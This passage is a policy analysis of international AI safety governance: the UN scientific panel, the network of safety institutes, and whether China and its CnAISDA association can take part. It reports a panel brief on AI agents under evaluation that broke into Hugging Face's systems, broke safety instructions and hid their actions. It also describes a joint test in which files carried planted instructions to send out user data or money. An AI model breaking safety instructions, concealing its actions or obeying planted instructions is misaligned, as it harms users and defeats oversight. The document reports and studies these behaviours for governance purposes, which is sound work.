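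That article, by a former negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how the panel came to be so separate from governments. His bloc wanted a modest link that would let governments give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger role for governments in nominating experts. Richer countries fiercely opposed any opening for government influence. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by contrast, governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. The AI panel has no stage for government review or approval, and the UN does not review its findings either.

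This independence reduces transparency between states, because the panel's findings can't be read as the position of China or the United States. If governments had been required to approve the text, Chinese officials would have had to say which sentences about AI risk they accepted and which they did not, and other governments would have learned something from their objections. But governments could also have weakened the text.

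### What the UN panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, five days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The report warns that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities, and covers seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) says that the co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

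According to Tanner and colleagues, the report estimates that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has roughly 15 percent. An official Chinese source could improve this kind of figure. But the panel's mandate confines it to existing research, so its estimate can be no better than what researchers already know about Chinese data centres.

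On 21 September the panel published its first thematic brief, about an incident in which AI agents that the American company OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the conclusions. The immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a sign that such systems would remain controllable.

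This brief comes closer to passing on information about an incident than anything else the two bodies have produced. But it is an expert analysis published after the event, not a warning from one government to another, and it was possible only because the incident had become public. A similar brief about a Chinese developer would depend on the developer, the victim or Beijing disclosing what had happened, which the panel cannot compel.

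A second brief, on capacity-building, followed in November. The term covers the skills, data, computing power and institutions that a country needs to benefit from AI. According to the UN Innovation Network's library page, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* finds that countries need not develop frontier models to benefit, and that users can more easily get around safety protections in some languages with little training data. The UN's record of the February vote shows that China's representative had urged the panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". Many developing countries wanted the same thing, and governments as a group ranked capacity-building first in the consultations before the Global Dialogue. The brief therefore does not show that China influenced the panel, through Song and Wang or otherwise.

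### Do the experts carry official knowledge?

These experts are arguably more than private individuals. Beijing chose Zeng, and according to the British government's panel list, members will "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries". The arrangement is therefore meant to carry knowledge into China as well as out of it, and it can do so without anyone disclosing secrets. A nominee who has read several drafts can explain to officials at home which risks foreign scientists take seriously and how strong they think the evidence is. Bengio and his writers can learn from Zeng's comments which claims a well-connected Chinese scientist finds unconvincing.

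The opposite view is based on the rules. Members of the UN panel serve in a personal capacity, and their remit excludes military AI, which a state would guard most closely. The International AI Safety Report disclaims endorsement by any government. A Chinese official who found a passage inconvenient could correctly say that independent experts wrote it.

The American withdrawal from the 2026 report suggests that a government nominee's presence matters less for technical content than what a country's companies and researchers publish. It is hard to see what the report lost on American AI after the US nominee left, since the leading American developers still reviewed drafts and American researchers still wrote chapters. This evidence is imperfect because Washington commented on earlier drafts. If the reasoning holds, Zeng's seat cannot make up for the missing Chinese frameworks.

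A stronger argument for including Chinese experts is that it helps give diplomats a shared vocabulary. The UN panel's September brief defines loss of control as the point at which people can no longer dependably steer, limit or shut down an autonomous AI system. The panel has two Chinese and two American members, so diplomats from either country can use that definition without appearing to adopt the other side's language. They could still disagree about whether a particular model came close to meeting it, but without a common definition they could easily spend a meeting discussing entirely different kinds of incidents without noticing.

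Some signs suggest that this vocabulary reaches Chinese institutions. The panel published the summary of its preliminary report in Chinese, although the full text is available only in English and French. In *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), China's state news agency Xinhua reported Bengio's warning that science cannot currently guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. But the article was in English, so it is better evidence of what China is willing to tell foreigners than of what its officials believe.

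## Why is China outside the network of AI safety institutes, and what does it miss?

Chinese experts help review published research on AI risk, but China is not in the network where government institutes compare how they test models. American reluctance is the most likely reason, although the evidence is circumstantial. China probably loses less than its absence suggests, because members publish much of their joint work. Its testers mainly miss the chance to check raw results against foreign colleagues' results and to influence shared methods while these are still drafts. The loss would grow if members began to exchange more sensitive findings, as Canada's institute has suggested they could.

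### How the network formed

Leaders at the Seoul summit in May 2024 announced the plan for the network in the *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (UK government, 2024). They described a "shared ambition to develop an international network among key partners", but did not say who counted as a key partner or how another country might become one. The possible joint work they listed included sharing information about models "as appropriate", monitoring AI incidents, building evaluations, and research security, which usually means protecting research from theft and misuse.

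The network's first members differed slightly from the statement's signatories. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) reports that US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced in September that Kenya would join. Germany and Italy had signed the statement but got no seats of their own, so only the EU delegation represented them.

The network was launched in San Francisco on 21 November 2024, according to its *Mission Statement* (2024). ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) reports that the US Departments of Commerce and State hosted the meeting and that the United States became the first chair. Members chose to work on AI-generated content, the testing of foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) and risk assessment. Shortly before the launch, Adan and colleagues observed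 that the network had no secretariat and no formal procedure for deciding eligibility. A country that wanted to join therefore had nowhere to apply and no rule to cite if a member objected.

In December 2025, members met in San Diego and dropped "safety" from the network's name. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents this as a renewed focus on the science of measurement, and says that Britain became the network's coordinator. When members gathered in Seoul in July 2026, UK AISI listed the same ten that had launched the network 20 months earlier. The United Arab Emirates, which Adan and colleagues also considered close to the frontier, was still outside the network, as was China.

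### What members do together

The most substantial joint work has been three testing exercises.

| Published | Models | What members tested | Members named as taking part |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | School maths, reading comprehension, performance in 14 languages | United States, Britain and Singapore, with input from others |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages; cybersecurity | All except the United States |
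| July 2025 | Six, labelled A to F | AI agents: fraud, data leaks and cybersecurity | All except the United States |

The November 2024 exercise shows most clearly what a member gains. The network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave the same openly available model the same school maths problems, with eight worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. Singapore's institute measured 89.9 percent accuracy, Britain's 94.8 percent and the United States' 96.4 percent. The three teams then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to two small details: how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text, and how much text the model could write. After the correction, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 percent.

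On the reading test, the institutes deliberately wrote different instructions for the model. Scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7, and the Americans, who had spent extra time refining their instructions, got the highest score. A government comparing two models could easily mistake a gap that large for a difference between the models.

For the February 2025 exercise, members translated 6,000 prompts to check whether safeguards that work in English also work in other languages. Singapore AISI's *Improving methodologies for AI model evaluations across global languages* adds that they ran more than 130,000 cybersecurity prompts and had AI agents attempt 40 cybersecurity tasks. The Australian government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists nine participants, not including the United States.

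The July 2025 exercise was the largest, and it tested agents, which are systems that use a model to plan, operate software tools and carry out a task. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one kind of task in which a user asks the agent for something harmless, such as reading a file, but the file contains a planted instruction to send the user's private data or money to a stranger. The agent passes if it ignores or refuses the planted instruction, and fails if it carries out any part of that instruction or refuses the harmless request.

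The agents did badly. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the best pass rate in any language was about 57 percent for one model and 35 percent for the other. In an earlier exercise built on ordinary conversation, the best rates reached about 99 percent. The institute warned that the dataset was small and that the exercises differed in several ways. The two models that members used to grade the agents disagreed with human graders about 23 and 28 percent of the time, usually by being too lenient. In the cybersecurity part, faults in the test environment affected 13 to 40 percent of the tasks the agents failed, so the scores may have understated what the models could do.

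Members used their own speakers to test Mandarin, one of the nine languages, so China's main language was covered despite its absence. But testers who live in China might have noticed local kinds of fraud that others would miss.

The network completed its first guidance for evaluators in July 2026. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) is for outside organisations that test models with existing benchmarks and grade the answers with software. It tells them to decide why they are testing and exactly which ability they want to measure, then to choose a benchmark that measures it and is neither too easy nor too hard. They should score every model in the same way, but they may vary the prompts if they want to find the best each model can do, because a prompt that suits one model may hide the ability of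 another. They should also check a sample of the automatic grades against human judgement.

The guidance is sound but narrow. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, most of the special problems of testing agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise could not. Governments worried about weapons or cyberattacks care a great deal about those subjects. UK AISI expects members to work next on best practice for agents.

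### What China can read, and what stays between members

Anyone in China can read the guidance and the reports on the joint tests, including the scores and the mistakes. They can also read the points on which members agree, published in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and in *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* from NIST, the American standards agency. Members intend outsiders to use this material. The guidance says that businesses and governments "in the Network and outside of it" will need good measurement.

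Other information does not reach the public. The July 2025 report describes models A to D by relative size and whether their weights are open, but does not name them. Technical staff from three institutes met weekly in late 2024, and their report includes the lessons but not the conversations. Thurnherr notes that participants in San Francisco also committed to sharing results from their domestic evaluations and how they interpret tests, again "as appropriate". It is unclear how much they have exchanged under that commitment.

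Her ranking of what the British and American institutes should share helps estimate what China misses. Members have published much of the material she would share by default, such as evaluation standards and testing software, so China misses little of it by being outside the network.

If the two institutes followed her advice, network members like France and Kenya would not receive the most sensitive material, such as results from unreleased models, so joining the network would not have given China access to it. Adan and colleagues also advised against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. They reasoned that companies cooperate with the American and British governments partly because those governments have power over them, which the network does not.

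That leaves the material Thurnherr would judge case by case, including unfinished research and forecasts of what future models will do. Any private information that members receive is probably of this kind. A Chinese institute can learn from the published reports that a small fault in its software might distort a score by six points, but it has no foreign colleagues to read its logs and find the fault.

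Canada's institute has suggested a larger role for the network's members. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED), says that evaluators could securely send findings on jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, to trustworthy parties such as members. It also proposes that members keep secret test questions in reserve, because public tests tend to end up in developers' training data. In February 2026, UK AISI still described what to share as an open question. If members adopted these suggestions, the network would carry warnings about weaknesses in particular models, and China could not get those warnings from public sources.

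Access to the network's published work also doesn't give China influence over it. CSIS expected the network to help shape safety practices around the world, and thought the EU might draw on its work when writing rules for frontier model developers. CSIS therefore saw the network as a way for Washington to protect the interests of American companies. Chinese companies that sell in Europe have the same interest in those rules, but no Chinese official is present when members discuss the methods.

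### Testing the explanations for China's absence

When the network met in San Francisco in November 2024, China had no national institute to send, as Elmgren and Guest documented that week in *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?*. Beijing and Shanghai had each set up a local body and were competing for national status. The Beijing body called itself "Beijing-AISI" and had hosted the British institute in October. Foreign officials would have had to guess which Chinese body spoke with authority.

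China's lack of an institute was a real difficulty, but it cannot have been decisive. Elmgren and Guest point out that the organisers invited Kenya and Australia, which had no institute either. Since February 2025 China has had CnAISDA, which it presents as its counterpart to the foreign institutes, but the network's membership has not changed. The lack of an institute can now explain China's absence only if members doubt that CnAISDA is a suitable partner.

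China did not sign the Seoul Statement of Intent, but signing did not decide who got a seat in the network. Kenya became a member without signing, while Germany and Italy signed and did not get their own seats. The comparison with Kenya is imperfect, because Kenya adopted the ministers' statement the day after the Statement of Intent was agreed and China did not. Still, the organisers had not invited China to the session where leaders agreed the Statement of Intent, so its missing signature looks more like an early result of its exclusion than a cause.

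American security concerns explain more of the pattern, though their link to the network is an inference. US officials announced the first list of members and hosted the launch. Elmgren and Guest mention reports that some US officials had opposed inviting China to Bletchley, and they describe Washington's general attitude to engaging with China as "frosty". When American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, the American side raised China's misuse of AI. That September, Raimondo said the list of scientists attending the San Francisco meeting was not yet settled. Elmgren and Guest took this as a hint that the organisers might accept individual Chinese researchers, although they had not invited the Chinese government.

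The most convincing explanation is that the United States kept China out of the network for security reasons, because this fits both Kenya's admission and the lack of any change after China created CnAISDA. None of these remarks is an official statement to that effect, however. The United States need not have formally vetoed China's membership. The network has no admission procedure, so other members may have preferred not to raise the matter, and some may share the American worry. China had still not been admitted by July 2026, even with Britain as coordinator.

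The remaining explanation is that China stayed away by choice because it prefers the United Nations. China expressed that preference in the Shanghai Declaration, issued at its AI conference in July 2024, which supports the UN as the main place for governing AI. *Can't leave China out of AI* (Li and Li, 2024) goes further, claiming that China's absence from Western-led groups reflected an "intention to distance itself" from Western efforts to set global norms. The article, by two academics, appeared in the state-owned China Daily with a note that the views were not necessarily the newspaper's.

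China's behaviour only partly supports this claim. It attended the AI summits at Bletchley, Seoul and Paris, and Elmgren and Guest concluded that Beijing clearly preferred to keep attending Western-led meetings, even while calling for the UN to lead. In July 2024, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, the two Tsinghua advisers to the International AI Safety Report, publicly argued that China should create an AI safety institute and take part in the network. They were not speaking for the government, but they are prominent enough that the idea was clearly not taboo.

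Elmgren and Guest suggest that Beijing might have held back even if it wanted to join, because it would have been embarrassing to build an institute on a Western model in order to enter a Western-led network and then be refused. A government that expects a refusal has good reason to say that it prefers another forum, so it is very difficult for an outsider to tell preference from exclusion, and both probably played a part.

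### The Chinese objection

Li and Li argued that China "must not be excluded" from setting global norms for AI. They pointed to its technical importance and to a China-led UN resolution on AI capacity-building that more than 140 countries had supported. In their view, China no longer only followed international rules but also helped write them. They also argued that rules made by a few rich countries would not represent the rest of the world.

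Complaining that China is excluded is in some tension with saying that it is keeping its distance on purpose. The two are compatible if the complaint is about the network's claim to speak for others. The network's ten governments may compare notes with whomever they like, but they also say they want to build "internationally recognised" approaches to measuring AI, and most countries had no say in those approaches. For now the guidance is voluntary and fairly uncontroversial, so little injustice results. The objection would be much stronger if regulators began to require the network's methods.

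### Should the network admit China?

Adan and colleagues described how partial admission might work. Core members would vote, lead working groups and see everything shared across the network, and would need strong cybersecurity. Associates could join working groups and see selected material, but not vote. Observers could contribute to particular projects. China's government might become an associate, or individual Chinese institutions might become observers. The candidates included the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which built a widely used testing platform called OpenCompass, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank within the industry ministry that runs its own evaluations.

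The main argument for admission is that the harm from dangerous AI systems would not be confined to the network's members, and that institutes can compare results across countries only if they measure in the same way. A second argument appeals more to American self-interest. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reported the view of former officials that safety talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the United States can benefit from engagement without trusting China or sharing its frontier models. Both discuss direct dealings between the two countries, but technical staff who test models together would probably learn at least as much about each other as diplomats do.

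But sharing information risks leaks, and Thurnherr expected that risk to grow with every additional recipient. This is a serious objection to full membership, since a core member would see everything the others share, but a much weaker objection to a limited role. The November 2024 exercise used a model that anyone could download and three public benchmarks, so a Chinese institute could have taken part without seeing anything secret.

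Candour would be harder to protect if China joined. Singapore's institute let other institutes examine a faulty result, and officials might be less willing to do that in front of a rival. Companies might also tell their own institutes less if they feared that the information would travel further. However, members already keep sensitive matters to smaller groups. The United States and Britain have a bilateral agreement between their institutes, and Adan and colleagues thought that methods for evaluating national security risks might be best kept among countries that already share intelligence. But if members moved more of their frank discussions into private groups, the network would become less useful to those with few bilateral ties, perhaps including Kenya.

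Another doubt is whether China would give as much as it received. The Seoul leaders said their cooperation should rest on "openness, transparency, and reciprocity", and a sceptic could reasonably expect a Chinese institute to collect methods and offer little in return. Members could find out through joint testing, by giving a Chinese institute the same open-weight model and benchmark as everyone else and asking for its code and logs. If its scores differed, the others could look for the reason, as the three institutes did in 2024. If it refused to hand over the logs, they would have lost very little. A successful test would not show that China would share dangerous findings about its own unreleased models, but other members aren't known to share such findings through the network either. Contributions are already uneven, since the United States does not appear among the participants in either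 of the 2025 exercises.

Whether the other members would benefit from admitting China depends largely on how Washington would react. In late 2024 the director of the US institute told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with the institute on testing. If the United States left because China was admitted, the other members would lose their link to that institute and gain a Chinese partner of uncertain value, which would leave most of them worse off. However, the United States may not oppose every kind of exchange with China. In September 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two governments had agreed to keep talking about AI safety amid accusations of AI theft.

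Beijing might also refuse a partial role, because a government that cares about its standing may find it humiliating to be a non-voting associate beside countries that do far less AI research. A joint test with one named Chinese institution would avoid much of this difficulty, since it would not require the network to create a seat for China or China to accept a lower status.

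## What is the China AI Safety and Development Association, and can it act as a counterpart?

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight universities, laboratories and think tanks. Since February 2025, it has been China's point of contact for foreign institutes that want to run joint tests. It is a plausible partner for discussing risks and comparing test methods. But there is no public evidence that it can obtain unreleased Chinese models or pass test results to another government, so for those purposes it is not equivalent to the British or American institute. Some of its members test models and would be better partners for technical work, though none clearly has permission to share more than it publishes.

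### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. According to *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, more than 150 people registered on site and over 140,000 watched online. The institute's dean, Xue Lan, chaired the meeting. He called the association China's equivalent of an AI safety institute and said that it would represent the Chinese side in dealings with such institutes around the world. The foreign guests named in Tsinghua's account came from universities, think tanks and an industry body, and none were from a safety institute.

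Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* sorts the founding members into three groups:

- Universities and research institutes: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.
- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute.
- Think tanks affiliated with the government: CAICT (the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology) and CCID (the China Center for Information Industry Development).

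The fullest study of the association is *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It describes Tsinghua as the association's centre because its listed address, telephone number and best-known figures are all there. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister who now leads a Tsinghua centre on international security, has been the association's main public advocate, although its website did not mention her at the time of the study. Its experts also include Zeng Yi, China's nominee to the International AI Safety Report.

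The Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". The English version drops "research", replaces "network" with "association" and puts safety before development. Singer and colleagues think the order may reflect a wish to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home. They also suggest that "association" may help avoid confusion with the international network of institutes. The organisers have not been consistent about the order, since the headline of Tsinghua's own account puts development first in English too.

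The word 安全 causes a more practical difficulty because, as DigiChina points out, it can mean either safety or security. Graylin, Triolo and colleagues report in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* that contacts close to Chinese regulators described the working definition as security and control of information. A Chinese and a foreign official could therefore agree to compare tests of AI 安全, then find that one had brought tests for politically sensitive answers and the other tests for help with biological weapons.

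CnAISDA's founding document is a six-point initiative, which Singer and colleagues reprint in Chinese and English. It puts the United Nations at the centre of consultations on governing AI, gives safety institutes a role in sharing best practices, and calls for more information sharing among researchers, companies and governments. For systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, the English text proposes "early warning thresholds", whereas the Chinese text proposes giving early warning about them. This may only be loose translation, but the Chinese wording is more demanding, because a warning requires someone to disclose that a particular system is dangerous, which agreeing on a threshold does not. Neither version specifies who would give the warning or who would receive it.

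### How Chinese experts got their institute

Singer and colleagues drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. In their account, a small group of well-connected experts took an idea from abroad and adapted it to Chinese politics.

Some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since at least the late 2010s, but early Chinese rules mostly dealt with politically sensitive content. In 2023 leading Chinese academics signed international statements about the risks of human extinction and uncontrolled AI development. At Bletchley that November, Britain and the United States announced the first two AI safety institutes, which gave the Chinese experts a model to copy.

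The idea surfaced publicly at a BAAI conference in June 2024, when several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by the American physicist Max Tegmark. A month later the party's Third Plenum, a leadership meeting that set economic and social policy for the next five years, called for an AI safety "supervision and regulation system". It did not specify which risks the system should cover, though the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations.

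Several groups appeared to compete for the role of national institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he showed a United Nations audience a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly analogous to a safety institute. DigiChina found that a website with the same Chinese name as CnAISDA had existed since that September, but it listed no people or organisations. In early November, experts in Beijing were still saying that China had not announced its counterpart. CnAISDA's name reappeared in Paris, backed by eight institutions.

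Fu explained in Paris why China chose a network, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy published her remarks as *傅莹在巴黎AI行动峰会期间谈AI安全与治理* (2025), or "Fu Ying discusses AI safety and governance during the Paris AI Action Summit". She said that many ministries, institutions and companies in China were working on AI safety, and that a network would let all of them take part and share what they knew. Singer and colleagues add that a network also meant that the government did not have to choose one institution over the others. Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit* gives a less flattering explanation, that Chinese research institutions had no unified leadership on safety and the government had perhaps not decided what it wanted. These explanations are compatible, and all of them imply that China had several candidates and did not choose between them. The design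 was not unusual, since Canada, France and India had also divided the work of a safety institute among existing organisations.

The Carnegie researchers could not establish which part of the government backed CnAISDA, what tasks it would eventually take on, or whether its English name was final. They found no sign that it had its own staff, research teams or budget. The presence of CCID, which mainly serves industry and had played little part in international AI discussions, also puzzled them. It might have been included to provide administrative support or to represent developers' interests.

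The study's emphasis on determined individuals is plausible but hard to check. The public record would look much the same if ministries had simply wanted China represented in foreign discussions and asked well-known professors to take part. The study partly allows for this, since it concludes that official backing probably came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions and less from worry about catastrophic risk.

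### State-backed coalition or loose network?

In February 2025 there was reason to doubt that the association had any official standing. DigiChina saw no clear indication that it was a government office, MLex's *Chinese association unveils AI safety, development initiative at Paris Summit* called it "semi-governmental", and Concordia AI noted that no government representative had yet publicly endorsed it. Geopolitechs went further, calling it "not even a concrete organization" because it had no secretariat or executive body.

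That July, Huo Fupeng, who runs a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) calls this the first public confirmation by an official. Huo's statement fits a guess by Singer and colleagues, who had suggested a month earlier that the commission might be the department behind the association. But Huo did not say that the commission supervised it.

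The doubts about its organisation have held up better. In October 2025, the Carnegie researchers reported in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* that CnAISDA still had no dedicated staff, no budget of its own and no website in Chinese. By contrast, Britain founded its institute with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA's English-only website suggests that its intended audience is foreign.

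Both descriptions of CnAISDA are therefore accurate but incomplete, because it has the state's support but very little organisation. Singer and colleagues think it could still be useful as a "docking point" for foreign governments. Its leaders' connections strengthen that case, because Xue or Fu could probably get a foreign institute's concern to senior officials. But those connections would not help if the institute wanted a test rerun, because CnAISDA has no technical team to do it.

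Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* predicted that the world AI organisation China proposed in 2025 would in effect replace CnAISDA as China's main body for AI safety governance. That had not quite happened by July 2026, when CnAISDA held an international meeting in Shanghai two days after the new organisation's founding ceremony. The two could easily coexist, since the new organisation is for governments and CnAISDA is for research institutions. The prediction might still prove right if Beijing gives the new organisation staff and money and leaves CnAISDA without them.

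### What CnAISDA has done since

CnAISDA organised a three-hour plenary on development and safety at WAIC in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI describes it as the conference's first main session to focus explicitly on AI safety. The speakers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both well known for warning about AI. Yu Xiaohui, who heads CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear fields. His warning carries some weight because CAICT advises the government and helps write technical standards.

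The plenary also released a revision of the safety commitments that Chinese companies had made in December 2024. Signatories now also commit to joining global dialogues on AI safety and sharing experience in finding, assessing and reducing risks. Concordia AI counted five new signatories, including the telecoms company ZTE, in addition to the original 17. However, AI Frontiers reported that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. Both reports could be right if DeepSeek stayed on the first-round list without endorsing the revision.

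CnAISDA provided the forum for these commitments, but CAICT and the industry alliance it works with did most of the work. CAICT and the alliance asked companies how they were carrying out the commitments and launched a website summarising 43 common practices. Concordia AI found the summaries rather generic, with little detail about individual companies. An action plan released at the same conference proposed shared platforms for safety tests that countries would mutually recognise. CnAISDA would be an obvious candidate to work on this, but Concordia AI noted that no government body had been publicly identified to carry out the plan.

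A year later the association held a smaller meeting. The Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) describes the event, held on 18 July 2026 with more than 70 participants. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the Netherlands, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, and science officials from foreign embassies. Yao presented his Tsinghua team's progress on safety benchmarks and automated evaluation, and argued that trust depends on open methods, shared standards and tests that others can reproduce. A researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scheme for rating how mature safety capabilities are. The participants also discussed the role of AI safety research institutions, which suggests that this role was still unsettled 17 months after the association's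 launch.

This agenda was closer to the international network's work than anything at the Paris event. But the account does not name a foreign safety institute among the participants, and members of national delegations were not necessarily government evaluators.

Tsinghua, Concordia AI and the Carnegie researchers have all described CnAISDA's activities, and none of them mentions an exchange of test results with a foreign institute. Participants in a closed-door meeting could have shared some privately, but there has probably been no exchange, because CnAISDA exists to represent China abroad and would have good reason to announce one, at least in general terms.

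The known technical contacts went through individual institutions. Beijing's municipal institute hosted the British institute in October 2024, before CnAISDA existed, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red-teaming. Diplomatic contacts have gone through ministries. When China and Britain held their first government dialogue on AI in Beijing on 20 May 2025, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department led the Chinese side. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* lists officials from four other Chinese government bodies but does not list CnAISDA. This omission is limited evidence against the association, because the account does not name the British institute either, even though its parent department took part.

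### Four tests of a counterpart

What a foreign institute needs from a counterpart depends on what they plan to exchange. It needs little more than competent people on the other side to compare published test methods. But to exchange results about unreleased models, or details of a serious incident, it needs a partner with a government mandate, access to those models, authority to share what it finds, and the ability to keep information confidential.

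| Test | CnAISDA | British institute | CAISI (United States) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government mandate | Partial: official support, no published remit | Yes: government body | Yes: government body |
| Access to unreleased models | None known | Yes, with developers' cooperation | Yes, with developers' cooperation |
| Authority to share results | None known | Some, limited by developers' trust | Some, limited by developers' trust |
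| Ability to keep confidences | Unknown | Probably good | Probably good |

Mandate is the criterion CnAISDA comes closest to meeting. Its leaders say it represents China, and an official has confirmed that the government supports it. But a government can support many associations without authorising any of them to speak for it. In the Chinese version of her Paris remarks, Fu used the phrase 对应AISI, which is closer to "corresponding to" a safety institute than to "equivalent", the word used in the English version. "Corresponding to" is a fair description, because CnAISDA fills the same position in meetings without the same powers. Mandates can also weaken in other countries. The American institute lost its founding director soon after the change of president in 2025, and the Commerce Department then renamed it while keeping many of its core functions.

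The British and American institutes clearly have better access to models than CnAISDA. They have jointly evaluated models from OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas CnAISDA has no known power over developers. According to Graylin and colleagues, Chinese frontier developers generally treat safety as a matter of complying with rules, so they have little reason to hand an unreleased model to an association that cannot require it. Chinese regulations do require companies that offer generative AI to submit documents, including evaluation datasets, to the state when they register their algorithms, but CnAISDA has no known role in that process.

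Outsiders can't easily judge what an organization has the authority to share, even in the case of the Western institutes, which depend on developers' goodwill. A CnAISDA member can share its own published benchmarks. To share any results about an unreleased Alibaba model, it would need at least Alibaba's consent and quite possibly a ministry's. That permission may become harder to get. Graylin and colleagues cite press reports from July 2026 that Beijing was considering limits on foreign access to China's most capable models, including unreleased ones.

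A foreign institute would also want to know where its information went after it reached CnAISDA. The association has no known rules about what its eight members may pass to one another. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds its own models, and CCID does some work for the military industry. Since March 2025, BAAI has been on the US Entity List, which restricts trade and technology transfers to named organisations. Developers have trusted the British and American institutes with models, which is some evidence that those institutes can keep secrets. But a Chinese institution would have its own doubts about them, because their governments share intelligence with each other.

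Some members of the international network would also struggle to pass these tests, since few have leading developers in their territory. CnAISDA's weaknesses are therefore a good reason to withhold sensitive results from it, but not to refuse to compare methods with it.

### Would another Chinese institution do better?

Foreign institutes could find most of CnAISDA's members before it existed. IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts* had already identified government-linked Chinese bodies doing similar work to the British and American institutes, and a note added in August 2025 says that it describes most of the network's members. The work looks roughly like this:

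| Body | Link to the state | Main role in AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| CnAISDA | Government support; supervising body unclear | Represents China to foreign institutes |
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Tests models, helps write standards, follows up company commitments |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Builds models, tests models, researches safety |
| BAAI | State-backed laboratory | Researches and tests models, convenes experts |
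| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Municipal institute, outside CnAISDA | Appears to test Chinese models, convenes experts |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | National regulator | Makes rules, and works through a standards committee |

CAICT is probably the strongest candidate for a technical partnership with official backing. ChinAI, a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, reported that CAICT had opened its first safety assessments of 2026 and invited companies to register. This shows that CAICT has a working relationship with developers, but not that they give it models before release. CAICT also asked signatories of the industry commitments about their safety teams and evaluation datasets, but the published summaries revealed little about individual firms. CAICT may have kept the answers confidential, or the companies may have told it very little.

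A partner also needs to care about similar risks. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank, probably CAICT, accepted that people could lose control of very advanced AI but gave the problem medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely soon. It also tested whether coding models had safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. A foreign institute might make quicker progress with the think tank on cyberattacks than on loss of control.

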